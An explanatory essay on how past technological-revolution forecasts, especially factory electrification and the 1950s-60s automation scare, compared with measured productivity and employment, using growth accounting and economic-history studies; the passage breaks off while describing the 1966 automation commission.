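# How Well Past Technological-Revolution Narratives Predicted Actual Economic Change

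## Technology forecasts and the data that test them

A technological-revolution narrative is a forecast that a new technology will raise output and change which jobs exist by roughly some date. Such narratives accompanied factory electricity, the automatic machinery of the 1950s, computers, the internet and "Industry 4.0" (a German label for networked factories). Economists can now check many of them against statistics on output, employment and technology use. People also use the older cases as evidence in arguments about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Their expectations depend a good deal on their choice of reference class, the set of past cases whose outcomes they take as the starting point for a new forecast.

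### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. A bakery that makes 1,000 loaves in 100 hours of work produces ten loaves an hour. If a bigger oven raises that to twelve, labour productivity has risen 20%, even though the bakers are no more skilled. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter in the agency's handbook of methods, lists new technology as one of many things that can raise labour productivity, along with better skills, better management, larger scale and more equipment per worker.

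Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to exclude the effect of added equipment. It is the part of output growth that remains after accounting for growth in labour and capital. In the bakery, if the extra oven capacity explains 15 percentage points of the 20% gain, the other five are TFP.

Growth accounting does this for a whole economy. Robert Solow set out the method in 1957, and the basic identity is short:

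output growth = TFP growth + (capital's income share × capital growth) + (labour's income share × labour growth)

Using the shares as weights assumes that firms compete and pay each input the value of what it adds. Under that assumption, if an input earns a third of all income, a 1% increase in its quantity raises output by a third of a percent. With constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, the shares sum to one.

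Suppose output grows 3% in a year, capital 4% and hours 1%, with capital earning a third of income and labour two thirds. Capital contributes about 1.3 percentage points of the output growth, labour about 0.7, and TFP the remaining 1. Labour productivity grows 2%, which is output growth minus the growth in hours. Half of that comes from TFP and half from workers having more capital to work with. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also separates out changes in the workforce's education and experience.

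Total factor productivity (TFP) is a residual, so it includes whatever statisticians fail to measure, such as economies of scale and better management. It also doesn't track invention year by year. In *Towards a Theory of TFP*, Carlaw and Lipsey simulated an economy with a known rate of technological change and found that TFP growth did not measure that change as it happened.

### What a single technology can add

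The same arithmetic works for a single kind of asset and is a useful check on bold forecasts. If an asset earns 2% of national income and its stock grows 25% a year, it contributes 0.02 × 25%, or 0.5 percentage points, to annual growth. The contribution is that small even though the stock doubles in a little over three years, which would look like a revolution to anyone watching shipments.

Computers, the real case for comparison, added less than 0.1 percentage points a year to US growth between 1959 and 1973 and 0.46 points a year in the late 1990s, according to figures in a National Academies volume. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel (2000) calculated this kind of contribution by multiplying each type of machine's income share by the growth of its stock and adding up the results.

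The income share is hard to measure because firms own their computers and nobody observes what the machines earn. Oliner and Sichel inferred it from what a computer would have to earn to be worth buying. For personal computers in 1997, the required earnings were about 68% of the machines' value per year: 4% as a normal net return, 30% to cover depreciation and 34% to cover the fall in price. At that rate, a stock of machines worth 3% of a year's national income would earn the 2% in the example above.

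Falling prices can also offset growth in the stock. If the stock grows 25% a year while its price falls 20%, its money value stays constant, and there is no particular reason for the income share to rise. So a technology can improve very fast for a long time without becoming a much larger part of the economy.

The method assumes that every kind of capital earns the same net return, so it would credit a warehouse of unused computers with a normal year's contribution to output. It also counts only the direct effect of owning more of the asset. If computers let a firm reorganise and the gain exceeds what the machines cost, the excess is counted in TFP and not attributed to computers. Oliner and Sichel themselves call the framework's explanation of growth superficial, because it leaves out whatever made the machines better and cheaper.

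A difference of half a point or a point in annual growth adds up over 10 or 30 years. The table shows output per hour growing from 100 at three steady rates.

| Growth per year | After 10 years | After 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5% | 116 | 156 |
| 2.0% | 122 | 181 |
| 2.5% | 128 | 210 |

An extra 1 pp a year therefore leaves output per hour about 10% higher after ten years and about 34% higher after thirty. Syverson notes in *What Can Be Done to Measure Productivity Better?* (2018) that a sustained change in productivity growth changes potential growth in income per person by the same amount. This makes a forecast of an extra 1 pp a large claim, twice the 0.5 pp in the worked example.

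### General purpose technologies

Most technologies never become a large enough part of the economy to affect national statistics. Economists call the ones that might "general purpose technologies", a term Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced in a 1995 paper. They meant technologies that create opportunities but leave other industries to work out the uses. An electric motor saves some energy by itself, but it saves much more once somebody designs a factory around it, and the motor makes that design work worth doing.

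Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw turned the idea into four criteria in 1998. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, give them as follows:

- wide scope for improvement and elaboration
- applicability across a broad range of uses
- potential for use in a wide variety of products and processes
- strong complementarities with existing or potential new technologies

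Two things are complementary when having more of one makes the other more valuable. *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure* (Cave, Waterson and Battisti, 2023) lists the same four criteria a little differently. It has one item on variety of uses where David and Wright have two, and its fourth is complementarity with other inputs, such as labour. This version is closer to what a forecaster of jobs and wages wants to know, because it covers whether the technology makes workers and other equipment more productive.

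The criteria deliberately leave out any mention of a productivity boom. In a later review, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey argue that the definition should rest on the technology's characteristics and leave its effect on the economy as an open question. Their example is the laser, which is used in hospitals, shops and observatories. They count it as general purpose, although it fitted into existing arrangements and caused no visible upheaval in the national figures. They add that only the early theoretical models made a slowdown followed by a surge inevitable. Calling a technology general purpose therefore does not imply that productivity growth will jump, though many forecasts assume it does.

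The criteria for the label also vary. The same review expands the original four to six, including the absence of close substitutes, and Cave and colleagues object that gas and electricity competed hard for household customers in the 1930s. As the list of candidates grew, David and Wright worried that history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. Their worry seems fair, because a forecaster who can add cases at will can get nearly any average from the list.

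### From invention to a visible gain

A lot of bad forecasting comes from treating two stages of a technology's progress as one. The stages are these: someone invents the technology, someone sells it, half of the potential users have it, firms reorganize their work around it, and productivity growth rises in the national statistics.

A hypothetical machine is invented in year 0 and first sold in year 5. Half of all firms own one by year 20, most have reorganised around it by year 30, and productivity growth picks up visibly in year 32. The adoption lag is the time from first commercial use to use by a stated share of firms, workers or households, here 15 years to reach half of firms. The productivity lag is the time from first commercial use to a visible rise in measured productivity growth, here 27 years. In year 20, an enthusiast who sees how widely the machine is used forecasts an immediate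 boom, while a sceptic who sees flat productivity statistics dismisses it. Both observations are accurate, but both conclusions are wrong because productivity growth does pick up, 12 years later.

Productivity gains are delayed for two main reasons. The first is the weighting already described. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam's gains in Britain came only after 1830. According to an IMF article (2025), he attributed this to the steam-powered sectors at first being too small a part of the economy to move the total. The second is that a technology needs complementary investment in new layouts, skills, software and organisation before it raises productivity. US factories, for instance, got just over half their power from electricity in 1919, and the big productivity gains came in the following decade. David and Wright list further reasons from the theoretical literature,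 including that old equipment and skills lose their value, potential users wait until the technology is cheaper and safer, and statisticians are slow to account for new goods.

Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, compares steam, electricity and information technology and finds that all three had big effects on productivity after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity. A figure for such a lag means almost nothing without its starting event. Newcomen's steam engines were pumping out mines from 1712, and Watt's much better engine went to work in the 1770s. Measured to 1830, the lag is nearly 120 years from Newcomen's engines and under 60 from Watt's. Bekar and colleagues argue that general purpose technologies rarely have a single start date. On their account, the electronic computer was clearly not a general purpose technology in 1950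 and clearly was by 1990, but its status in the years between is debatable.

David did more than anyone to popularise the comparison between the electric dynamo and the computer, but he and Wright warned against turning past lags into a timetable. In their view, the history of electricity could show in 1999 that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge had to come or when it would.

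### Four questions for every forecast

A technology forecast usually combines several claims about the direction, size and timing of change, and about who will gain and who will lose. It can be right on some of these claims and badly wrong on others.

Suppose someone predicts that office machines will double output per clerk within ten years (growth of 7.2% a year) and put half the clerks out of work. Instead, output per clerk rises 25% per decade and the number of clerks grows. The forecast was right that output per clerk would rise, but it predicted four times the actual gain over the ten years, and the doubling comes about 21 years late. It was also wrong about whether employment would rise or fall. Calling the whole forecast "broadly correct" or "a failure" would leave out most of this information.

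Identifying winners and losers requires separate data because productivity is an average. Output per hour can rise while an occupation disappears or wages stagnate. History doesn't settle the question either. Crafts concluded that the First Industrial Revolution, a common source of the fear that new machines impoverish workers, is not a template for a general purpose technology doing major harm to workers' living standards.

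### Why the scoring is hard

Many forecasts are too vague to be proven wrong. The IMF article suggests that the world may be living through a fourth industrial revolution "as groundbreaking as those that came before". That may be true, but the claim gives no quantity or date, so almost any set of productivity figures would be consistent with it. A prediction that gains will come "eventually" has the same defect. To score such a claim, readers have to supply the missing number themselves, and their choice will depend on how generous they are to the forecast.

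Even a precise forecast is hard to test because nobody can observe the same economy without the technology. Cave and colleagues studied five general purpose technologies and report that a suitable base case for measuring impact is commonly missing, and that earlier and accompanying technologies shaped the effects of each one. Growth accounting only partly solves this problem. It attributes 0.46 percentage points of annual growth to computers, but without computers firms would have spent the money on other things that would also have contributed to growth.

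The statistics also keep changing after publication. Glaser, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?*, tracked the official estimates for every quarter from 2000 to 2015. The first estimate and the one five years later differed by an average of 1.64 percentage points, up or down, which is larger than the whole effect that most technology forecasts predict. These are quarterly figures at annual rates, and the revisions largely cancel out over a decade, though the average revision was still downward by 0.32 percentage points.

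Jacobs and van Norden (2016), in *Why are initial estimates of productivity growth so unreliable?*, explain why initial estimates are less reliable for productivity than for output or employment. Productivity varies less than output, so an error of a given size matters more. It also depends on both output and inputs, and revisions to the two do not move together closely enough to cancel out.

Estimates of productivity growth can be revised decades later. *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) traces estimates of underlying total factor productivity growth in particular years by the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget projections for the US Congress. The earliest estimate the paper shows for 1999 is 1.3%, but after revisions published in 2021 it was 2.6% or 2.7%. Anyone who had judged a 1990s forecast about computers against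 the earlier figure would have needed to judge it again.

New source data explain only some of the changes in the perceived trend. Goto and colleagues find that the largest changes come from hindsight, because only later years show whether a good year's growth was temporary or the start of a trend. For example, the official figure for actual TFP growth in 2010 stayed around 3.0%, while the budget office's figure for the underlying rate that year began at 1.2%, drifted down to 0.6%, and then jumped to 3.0% in March 2021, when the office revised its estimate of how much of the growth had been recovery from the recession.

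## Electric power in factories, 1880s to 1930s

American factories probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. Steam engines supplied about 80% of the power for factory machines at the turn of the century, but by 1929 motors supplied 78% of it. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructs the change from what engineers and factory owners wrote at the time. The table shows his figures for motors alongside productivity estimates by the economist John Kendrick, which most later work starts from. All figures except the motors' share are indexed to 1899 = 100.

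| Year | Motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital | Hours worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 | 139 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 | 174 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 | 165 |

In the first twenty years covered by the table, electric motors went from rare to the main source of factory power. Output per hour grew by little more than 1% a year during that time, and output per unit of capital kept falling. Over the next decade, output per hour rose 72%.

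### What engineers expected

Electrical firms first sold motors as a way to burn less coal. An engineer with the Crocker-Wheeler Electric Company recalled in 1901 that many factories had bought electric power on a promise to cut their coal bills by 20 to 60%. The promise was roughly accurate, although the typical saving in the plants Devine describes was at the bottom of that range, at 20 to 25%. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a finished product, so even a 60% saving would have cut total costs by less than 2%. The fuel savings had almost nothing to do with later changes in productivity.

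The same engineer added that customers were finding other, "indirect" savings that nobody had promised them. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports and said that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30%, or even more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. He was describing plants that had already converted, but his figure also works as a forecast for other plants.

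Crocker's estimate was too low for manufacturing as a whole, if electricity deserves most of the credit for what followed. Motors' share of factory power rose by roughly 73 percentage points between 1899 and 1929. If every plant had gained 25% when it switched, average output per hour would have risen by about 18%. It actually rose by 120%. This calculation is crude, because a plant could change its wiring and layout again long after buying its first motor. Still, either later plants gained far more than Crocker's did, or something other than motors caused most of the increase. Crocker also didn't say when the gains would come. A reader who expected them to appear in the national figures within ten years would have been disappointed, because output per hour in all manufacturing rose only 14% from 1899 to 1909.

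Forecasts about particular machines did better. A speaker at an engineers' meeting in 1895 expected small electric cranes to transform the handling of materials, because workers often spent longer moving a piece into and out of a machine than cutting it. By 1912 another engineer thought the value of clear headroom for cranes was too well known to need comment. The 1895 speaker was right about the direction of change but gave no figure or date to check.

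In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn confidently predicted that factories would "soon" give even very small machines their own motors. They did, but it took fifteen or twenty years. In 1926 F. H. Penney of General Electric thought individual motors predominated in new installations, but he still found it hard to choose between individual and shared motors without knowing all the conditions in a plant. In the 1890s Dunn's more cautious colleagues had advised against individual motors for all but the largest machines. They judged the costs of the time correctly but did not foresee that smaller machines would eventually get their own motors too.

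The best forecast in Devine's collection is F. B. Duncan's, also from 1904. Duncan argued that electrical operation would make no permanent advance until engineers designed the motor and the machine tool for each other. This forecast about complementary investment held up well, although the redesign probably took longer than Duncan hoped. A 1928 textbook still described only a "trend" towards building the motor into the tool.

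These engineers said little about who would gain or lose. Crocker noted that many plants cut their labour costs while raising output, which was good for owners and possibly bad for workers. Total hours in manufacturing rose 74% between 1899 and 1919, then fell 5% in the 1920s. If output had not changed, the productivity gain of the 1920s would have cut hours by 42%, but output grew 64%, which offset nearly all of that reduction. These totals do not show what happened to people whose jobs disappeared.

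### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Before electricity, a typical factory ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. The engine or wheel turned a metal shaft, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts connected this "line shaft" to shorter shafts, and more belts ran down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft, even if the work called for a different arrangement.

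All the shafting turned from morning until night, even when most of the machines stood idle. Turning it took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power, by contemporary estimates. A broken shaft could stop a whole room. Large plants had thousands of feet of shafts and belts, and machine operators had to fill the oilers every day and tighten the belts as they stretched.

The first manufacturers to buy large motors removed the steam engine, put a motor in its place and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, which Crocker visited in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill had gained the use of water power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor worked as it had before.

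H. C. Spaulding, a mechanical engineer, had already pointed out in 1891 that this missed most of the benefit. He proposed dividing the machines into groups and giving each group a short shaft and its own motor. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, was probably the first large factory to work this way, with 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in some 40 shops. This arrangement, called group drive, let a manager shut down one department while another worked overtime. It also removed the need for belt holes between floors, through which fire could spread, so many firms got lower insurance premiums.

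Group drive gave architects some freedom too. The Keating Wheel Company's 1897 factory in Connecticut had six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power by belt from a central shaft. But inside each shop, the machines still had to line up under a shaft.

Unit drive replaced the shafts with a separate motor for each machine, usually mounted directly on it. Because wires could carry power anywhere in the factory, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that parts moved from one operation to the next without crossing the floor and coming back. David and Wright stress that this made single-storey factories with a straight flow of materials practical. The buildings could also be lighter, because the roof and walls no longer had to carry tons of rotating metal.

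Clearing the ceiling brought several smaller improvements. Cranes could travel anywhere in the plant, lamps and skylights could go where the belts had been, and overhead shafts no longer scattered oily dust. Motors also held a steadier speed than slipping belts. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. The Scovill Manufacturing Company in Connecticut adopted unit drive mainly so that it could keep expanding without rehanging its shafts, according to a case study that Devine cites.

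S. M. Vauclain, who ran the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts. Electric drive mattered because it allowed a factory to be organised differently, whereas the salesmen of the 1890s had compared motors with steam engines and promised lower coal bills.

Nobody collected statistics on how many factories used each system, which weakens this account. Devine used textbooks, technical debates, the design of machine tools and the supply of electricity to date the spread of unit drive to the years after the First World War. Kendrick's figures offer some indirect support. Machines in a group rarely all need full power at once, so a shared motor can be fairly small. Individual motors must each meet their own machine's peak demand, and their combined capacity was often five to seven times that of a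 shared motor. Widespread unit drive should therefore have sharply increased horsepower relative to other capital. From 1919 to 1929, the power capacity of American factories rose 47% while their capital rose only 8%. In the previous decade, power capacity had risen more slowly than capital.

### Why firms waited

Most manufacturers already had working factories, which David and Wright consider the largest cause of the delay. In an invented example, an old steam-powered mill makes a batch of cloth for $100 in wages, coal and materials. A new electric mill would do it for $85, plus $20 a batch for the building and machines. A newcomer would build the electric mill, since a new steam mill would cost about $120 a batch. The owner of the old mill has already paid for it, so he compares $100 with $105 and sensibly keeps using steam, and national productivity does not rise.

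Partial conversion appealed to firms for the same reason. A firm could add a few motors to its existing shafts at modest cost and count as electrified, but it would get little of the gain from a new layout. Unit drive usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) cites a 1923 study of Japanese spinning mills that put the difference in equipment costs at 10 to 27%. That range excludes the savings from a lighter building, which were available only to firms putting up a new one.

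The machines and motors were not ready either. Toolmakers had designed their products for belts and pulleys, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their range to individual motors. Direct-current motors could vary their speed but were expensive and needed attention. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler but ran at a nearly fixed speed. The fixed speed mattered less as factories moved to specialised machines that did one job all day, a trend the engineer H. B. Emerson noted in 1904.

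In 1909, manufacturers generated the power for 64% of the motor capacity in their factories. Small firms often couldn't afford a power plant, so they rented space in buildings with a shared shaft. Steam turbines gave utilities an advantage, because larger turbines were much cheaper per unit of power and utilities had enough customers to use very large ones. By 1919, utilities supplied the power for 57% of factories' motor capacity.

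State regulation also helped by freeing utilities from many separate town governments, and investors put money into companies that ran whole regional networks. David and Wright say factory electrification gained real momentum in 1914–17, when utilities' inflation-adjusted prices fell substantially and their generating capacity overtook that of the factories. Some utilities had already realized that customers needed help as well as current. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free.

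These explanations are compatible. Cheap power after about 1914 made unit drive attractive for new factories, the war hindered their construction, and the 1920s were a good time to invest. The explanations also imply that the long delay was partly due to chance. Without the war, the surge might have started some years earlier and been less abrupt.

### The 1920s surge and the price of labour

Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. David and Wright estimate that it grew only 0.2% a year in 1909–19. Growth then rose to 5.3% a year in 1919–29 and fell to slightly under 2% in 1929–37.

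The period of fast growth began close to a war and a sharp recession, so some of the growth could be recovery. David and Wright address this by comparing trends in labour productivity that exclude the war years. Trend growth rose from 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1% in 1919–29. This deals with much of the problem, though a trend that starts in 1919 may still include some recovery.

The acceleration was also broad. TFP growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, and the exception, transportation equipment, had seen exceptionally fast TFP growth in the previous decade. David and Wright use the economist Arnold Harberger's comparison of growth that rises everywhere at once to yeast, and growth that appears in unrelated places to mushrooms. The 1920s pattern looks like yeast, which points to causes that reached most of manufacturing, and electric power was one of them.

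Between 1899 and 1909, capital per unit of output rose in every major industry group. In the 1920s it fell in all but two of seventeen groups, and capital productivity improved more where electrification had gone further. David and Wright (1999), in *Early twentieth century productivity growth dynamics*, identify this reversal as the immediate source of the productivity surge. One would expect such a fall in factories that had removed heavy shafting and were moving materials through the same space faster.

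The labour market also changed as factories electrified. More than a million Europeans a year had emigrated to the United States in the decade before 1914. The war stopped this immigration, and Congress then passed laws restricting it in the early 1920s. After 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70% more, relative to general prices, than it had ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring, and workers changed jobs less often.

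David and Wright argue that expensive labour and electric power reinforced each other. A factory with a continuous flow of materials wasted less of its workers' time, but a careless worker could disrupt much more of the factory. Managers therefore had a reason to pay for reliable workers and keep them. Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, also let individual workers control their own machines.

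Output per hour and output per machine tended to rise together across industries. If firms had only been replacing expensive workers with machines, output per hour should have risen most in industries where output per machine did worst. The pattern is decent evidence for reorganisation, but not decisive, because a strong boom also produces it. A busy factory gets more output from both its workers and its machines.

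Factory workers fared much better during the decade than a forecast of mass displacement would have implied. Their real wages generally rose, and their hours fell slightly overall. But the closed border that raised their pay also kept out people who would have come to take such jobs, and a full account of winners and losers should include them.

### Britain and Japan

Comparing the United States with other countries should help separate the effects of electricity from those of conditions peculiar to America. Britain's economy was mediocre in the 1920s, with an overvalued pound and shrinking export markets, and the country was late to build large power stations. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board only in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933.

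British factories nonetheless followed a similar pattern. David and Wright report that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew 0.6% a year before the First World War and 1.9% a year in 1924–37. Capital per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group. Growth was faster after 1929 than before, which fits the later arrival of cheap power. They conclude that Britain had essentially matched American electrification by the end of the 1930s, because a latecomer can copy a developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes.

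Expensive labour can't have caused the American productivity surge by itself. Real labour costs in manufacturing rose by about 4.5% a year in both Britain and the United States between 1913 and 1924, but total factor productivity growth then accelerated by about five percentage points in the United States and by little more than one in Britain. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more practice at adapting to high wages, and that American high schools supplied more of the literate, numerate workers the new factories needed. Both suggestions are plausible, but they make the explanation more complicated.

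Japan skipped much of the steam age. Its small weaving sheds and match factories could not afford steam engines, and small electric motors let them mechanise for the first time. By 1930 its switch to electric power was more complete than America's. The economist Ryoshin Minami estimated that manufacturing TFP grew 2.2% a year in 1908–20, 4.3% in 1920–30 and 2.2% again in 1930–38. This closely matches the American pattern, with a lower peak. The match depends on using Minami's estimates, because an older set shows Japanese manufacturing productivity growing more slowly in the 1920s than in the years around them. David and Wright prefer Minami's for good reasons, including their adjustments for working hours and idle capital.

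Ristuccia and Solomou dispute that Britain caught up with the United States at all in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* (2014). They measured electricity used per factory worker in five countries. American workers used about three times as much as European ones for most of the interwar period. By the mid-1930s, Britain, France, Germany and Japan had reached roughly the American level of 1920. British manufacturers also paid around 50% more per unit of electricity than their American competitors.

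The two findings are compatible, because a country can run nearly all its factory machines on electricity and still have few, small machines. Which measure matters depends on how electricity raised productivity. If the gain came from removing shafts and so improving factory layout, the share of machines with motors is the better measure, and Britain did catch up. If it came from giving each worker more power, Britain remained far behind. The evidence from factory floors favours the layout explanation, but both probably mattered.

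Productivity diverged across the five countries even though four of them, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, adopted electricity along similar paths. Ristuccia and Solomou find that labour productivity growth rose in Britain and Japan over the interwar period as a whole. French growth roughly doubled in the 1920s and then stagnated in the 1930s. German growth rose from 2.1% a year before the war to 2.8% in 1925–38, a difference too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations. A forecaster in 1920 who knew how fast each country would electrify could not have predicted which would have a productivity boom.

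### How much of the surge was electricity?

*The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) re-estimates American productivity for 38 industries. It accounts better for workers' rising education, which Kendrick's figures had partly counted as total factor productivity (TFP). The revised estimates still show a surge in manufacturing, where TFP grew 4.7% a year in the 1920s, compared with 1.63% for the private economy as a whole.

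They then estimated how much of that 1.63% came from electricity. Productivity growth inside electric utilities and the makers of electrical machinery contributed 0.07 percentage points. To estimate the benefit to other manufacturers, they compared 19 manufacturing industries and found that TFP accelerated more where electric horsepower per hour of work grew faster. This relationship implied a gain of 0.60 points a year in manufacturing. Manufacturing made up 26% of the private economy, so that adds 0.16 points to the total. Electricity's contribution was therefore about 0.23 points a year, or 14% of TFP growth.

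That is surprisingly small given electricity's reputation. But comparing industries can only detect benefits that were larger in some than in others, so the calculation would not capture the effect of unit drive if it helped nearly all of them by a similar amount. The same regression predicts an acceleration of 2.4 percentage points even for an industry with no growth in horsepower per hour. Electricity could be responsible for some of this common gain, but so could education, high wages or the business climate, and nineteen industries are too few to separate their effects. Bakker and colleagues advise caution about these estimates.

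Ristuccia and Solomou looked for the same relationship in 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. Electricity use grew faster than output in 79 of them, but growth in electricity per worker was only weakly correlated with growth in labour productivity (0.22). This is evidence against a quick, automatic effect. It is weaker evidence against Devine's account, in which the gain comes after a firm has rearranged its factory, because five years that include the bottom of a depression are a poor period in which to look for a delayed gain.

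The economic historian Alexander Field accepts that electricity helped American manufacturing in the 1920s, but argues that a broader set of innovations drove growth between the wars. He also called 1929–41 the most technologically progressive period of the century. Bakker and colleagues reject that ranking because they estimate that total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.86% a year in 1929–41, more slowly than in 1948–60 or 1960–73. The boom of the 1920s was concentrated in factories, which made up less than half of the economy. In the 1930s, TFP growth in manufacturing halved, but gains in shops, railways and farms more than offset the slowdown, so Bakker and colleagues still find faster economy-wide TFP growth in the 1930s than in the 1920s.

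The size of electricity's contribution to national productivity growth is disputed, but it can be put between 0.23 and about 1.1 percentage points a year. The low figure comes from Bakker and colleagues. The high figure credits electricity with the whole acceleration in manufacturing TFP, from an average of about 0.4% a year in 1899–1919 to 4.7% in the following decade, multiplied by manufacturing's share of the economy. It omits whatever electricity did for shops and homes, but it is surely too high for factories alone, because it leaves nothing for expensive labour, better schooling or Henry Ford's assembly methods. Even the high figure applies to only one decade, which began more than 35 years after the first factory motor.

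## The automation scare of the 1950s and 1960s

After the Second World War, forecasts about automatic machinery were mostly about jobs, which the engineers who promoted factory electricity had discussed far less than coal and floor space. Several writers expected computers to run factories almost without workers, and the more pessimistic ones expected mass unemployment. In 1965, a national commission rejected most of these fears. It was much more accurate about unemployment, although it had some advantages that the alarmists lacked.

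### What the forecasters claimed

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), warned early that automation would cause unemployment. In an August 1949 letter to Walter Reuther, the president of the auto workers' union, he predicted "the factory without employees" and said that under existing management the resulting unemployment "can only be disastrous" (quoted in Bailey, *Were the Luddites right*). A year later, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour. He predicted that workers competing with it would have to accept a slave's terms, and that the slump would make the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke".

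People who quote Wiener usually leave out his conditions. According to a news report from the time, reproduced on the blog Afflictor, he said that a war with Russia would bring the automatic age into full swing in under five years. He also thought that wise use of the machines could give everyone more leisure. No war with Russia came, so nobody can test his five-year forecast. But automatic machinery spread under roughly the kind of management Wiener distrusted, and the depression he warned of did not follow.

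John Diebold, a consultant who helped popularise the word "automation" in the 1950s, called it a way of "thinking as much as it is a way of doing". He argued that firms should redesign a whole production or office process as one system instead of automating it machine by machine. Factory engineers had learned much the same thing about electric motors. Diebold's advice was good, but it contained no quantity or date that anyone could check. His later book *Beyond Automation* stressed that technological change was accelerating. The sociologist Daniel Bell, reviewing it in The New York Review of Books in August 1965, objected that nobody had defined what was accelerating.

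Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, made the boldest technical forecasts. In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, he announced "machines that think, that learn, and that create". The two expected these machines to handle the full range of human problems in "a visible future", as Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) recounts. In *The shape of automation for men and management*, Simon (1965) predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) dates that sentence to 1956, while AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in an online list of AI forecasts, traces it to the 1965 book, but the forecast was badly wrong on either date.

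Simon did not expect mass unemployment, though, and called automation a "bogeyman" in a May 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books. He argued from comparative advantage. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, firms will use computers for arithmetic, where the gain is largest. They will then employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers.

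The best-known alarm came on 22 March 1964, when a group of professors, activists and technologists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". Its signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The signers wrote that cybernation was creating "a system of almost unlimited productive capacity which requires progressively less human labor" (quoted in Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed*). They presented a jobs crisis as imminent and wanted large public works and a redistribution of income. A magazine article from that year, reproduced in CESJ (2012), called them "far-out thinkers".

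### The 1966 Commission

Johnson (1964), in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, proposed a commission on automation about two weeks before the memorandum went out. Congress created it that August. Its fourteen members included Reuther, Bell, Robert Solow (who had set out growth accounting in 1957) and Thomas Watson of IBM, who took no part in any recommendation about computers because his company sold them.

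In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress reasoned that unemployment rises unless output growth matches the growth in output per hour plus the growth in the labour force, minus any fall in average working hours. For the coming decade, the Commission expected output per hour to grow about 2.8% a year and the labour force about 1.9%, while hours fell by perhaps 0.3% or 0.4%. Output therefore had to grow by more than 4% a year to keep unemployment steady, but it had seldom grown faster than 3.5% a year for long.

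Faster productivity growth made full employment harder to reach, but whether the country reached it depended on total spending, which the government could influence. The Commission's summary was "Technology eliminates jobs, not work." Output grew only 2.4% a year in 1953–60, and unemployment rose. Growth then picked up to about 4.5% a year, helped by a large tax cut in 1964, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965.

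Many alarmists held the "structural" view that machines had made unskilled workers unemployable no matter how much people spent. The Commission compared the labour market to a queue, with employers hiring from the front and the least educated waiting at the back. If weak spending was causing unemployment, a boom should help the people at the back most. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among workers with eight years of schooling or less, and from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates, which is hard to reconcile with the structural view. Bell added that Solow had found that regional differences in unemployment did not widen during the 1950s.

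The productivity figures did not show a revolution either. Annual growth in output per hour in the private economy rose substantially, from 2% before 1947 to 3.2% afterwards, but the later figure was only 2.5% without farming. More than half of the acceleration therefore came from farms and from people leaving them, and very little of that was related to computers.

The Commission also examined how long inventions took to reach the market and spread. One study it ordered found that, for 20 major innovations, the average time from technical discovery to commercial introduction had fallen from 37 years before 1920 to 14 years after 1945. Another study of 12 innovations found that it took between one and 15 years for half the firms in an industry to copy the first user. The Commission inferred that nearly any technology able to change the economy by 1975 must already be in commercial development,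 so its staff could list the candidates.

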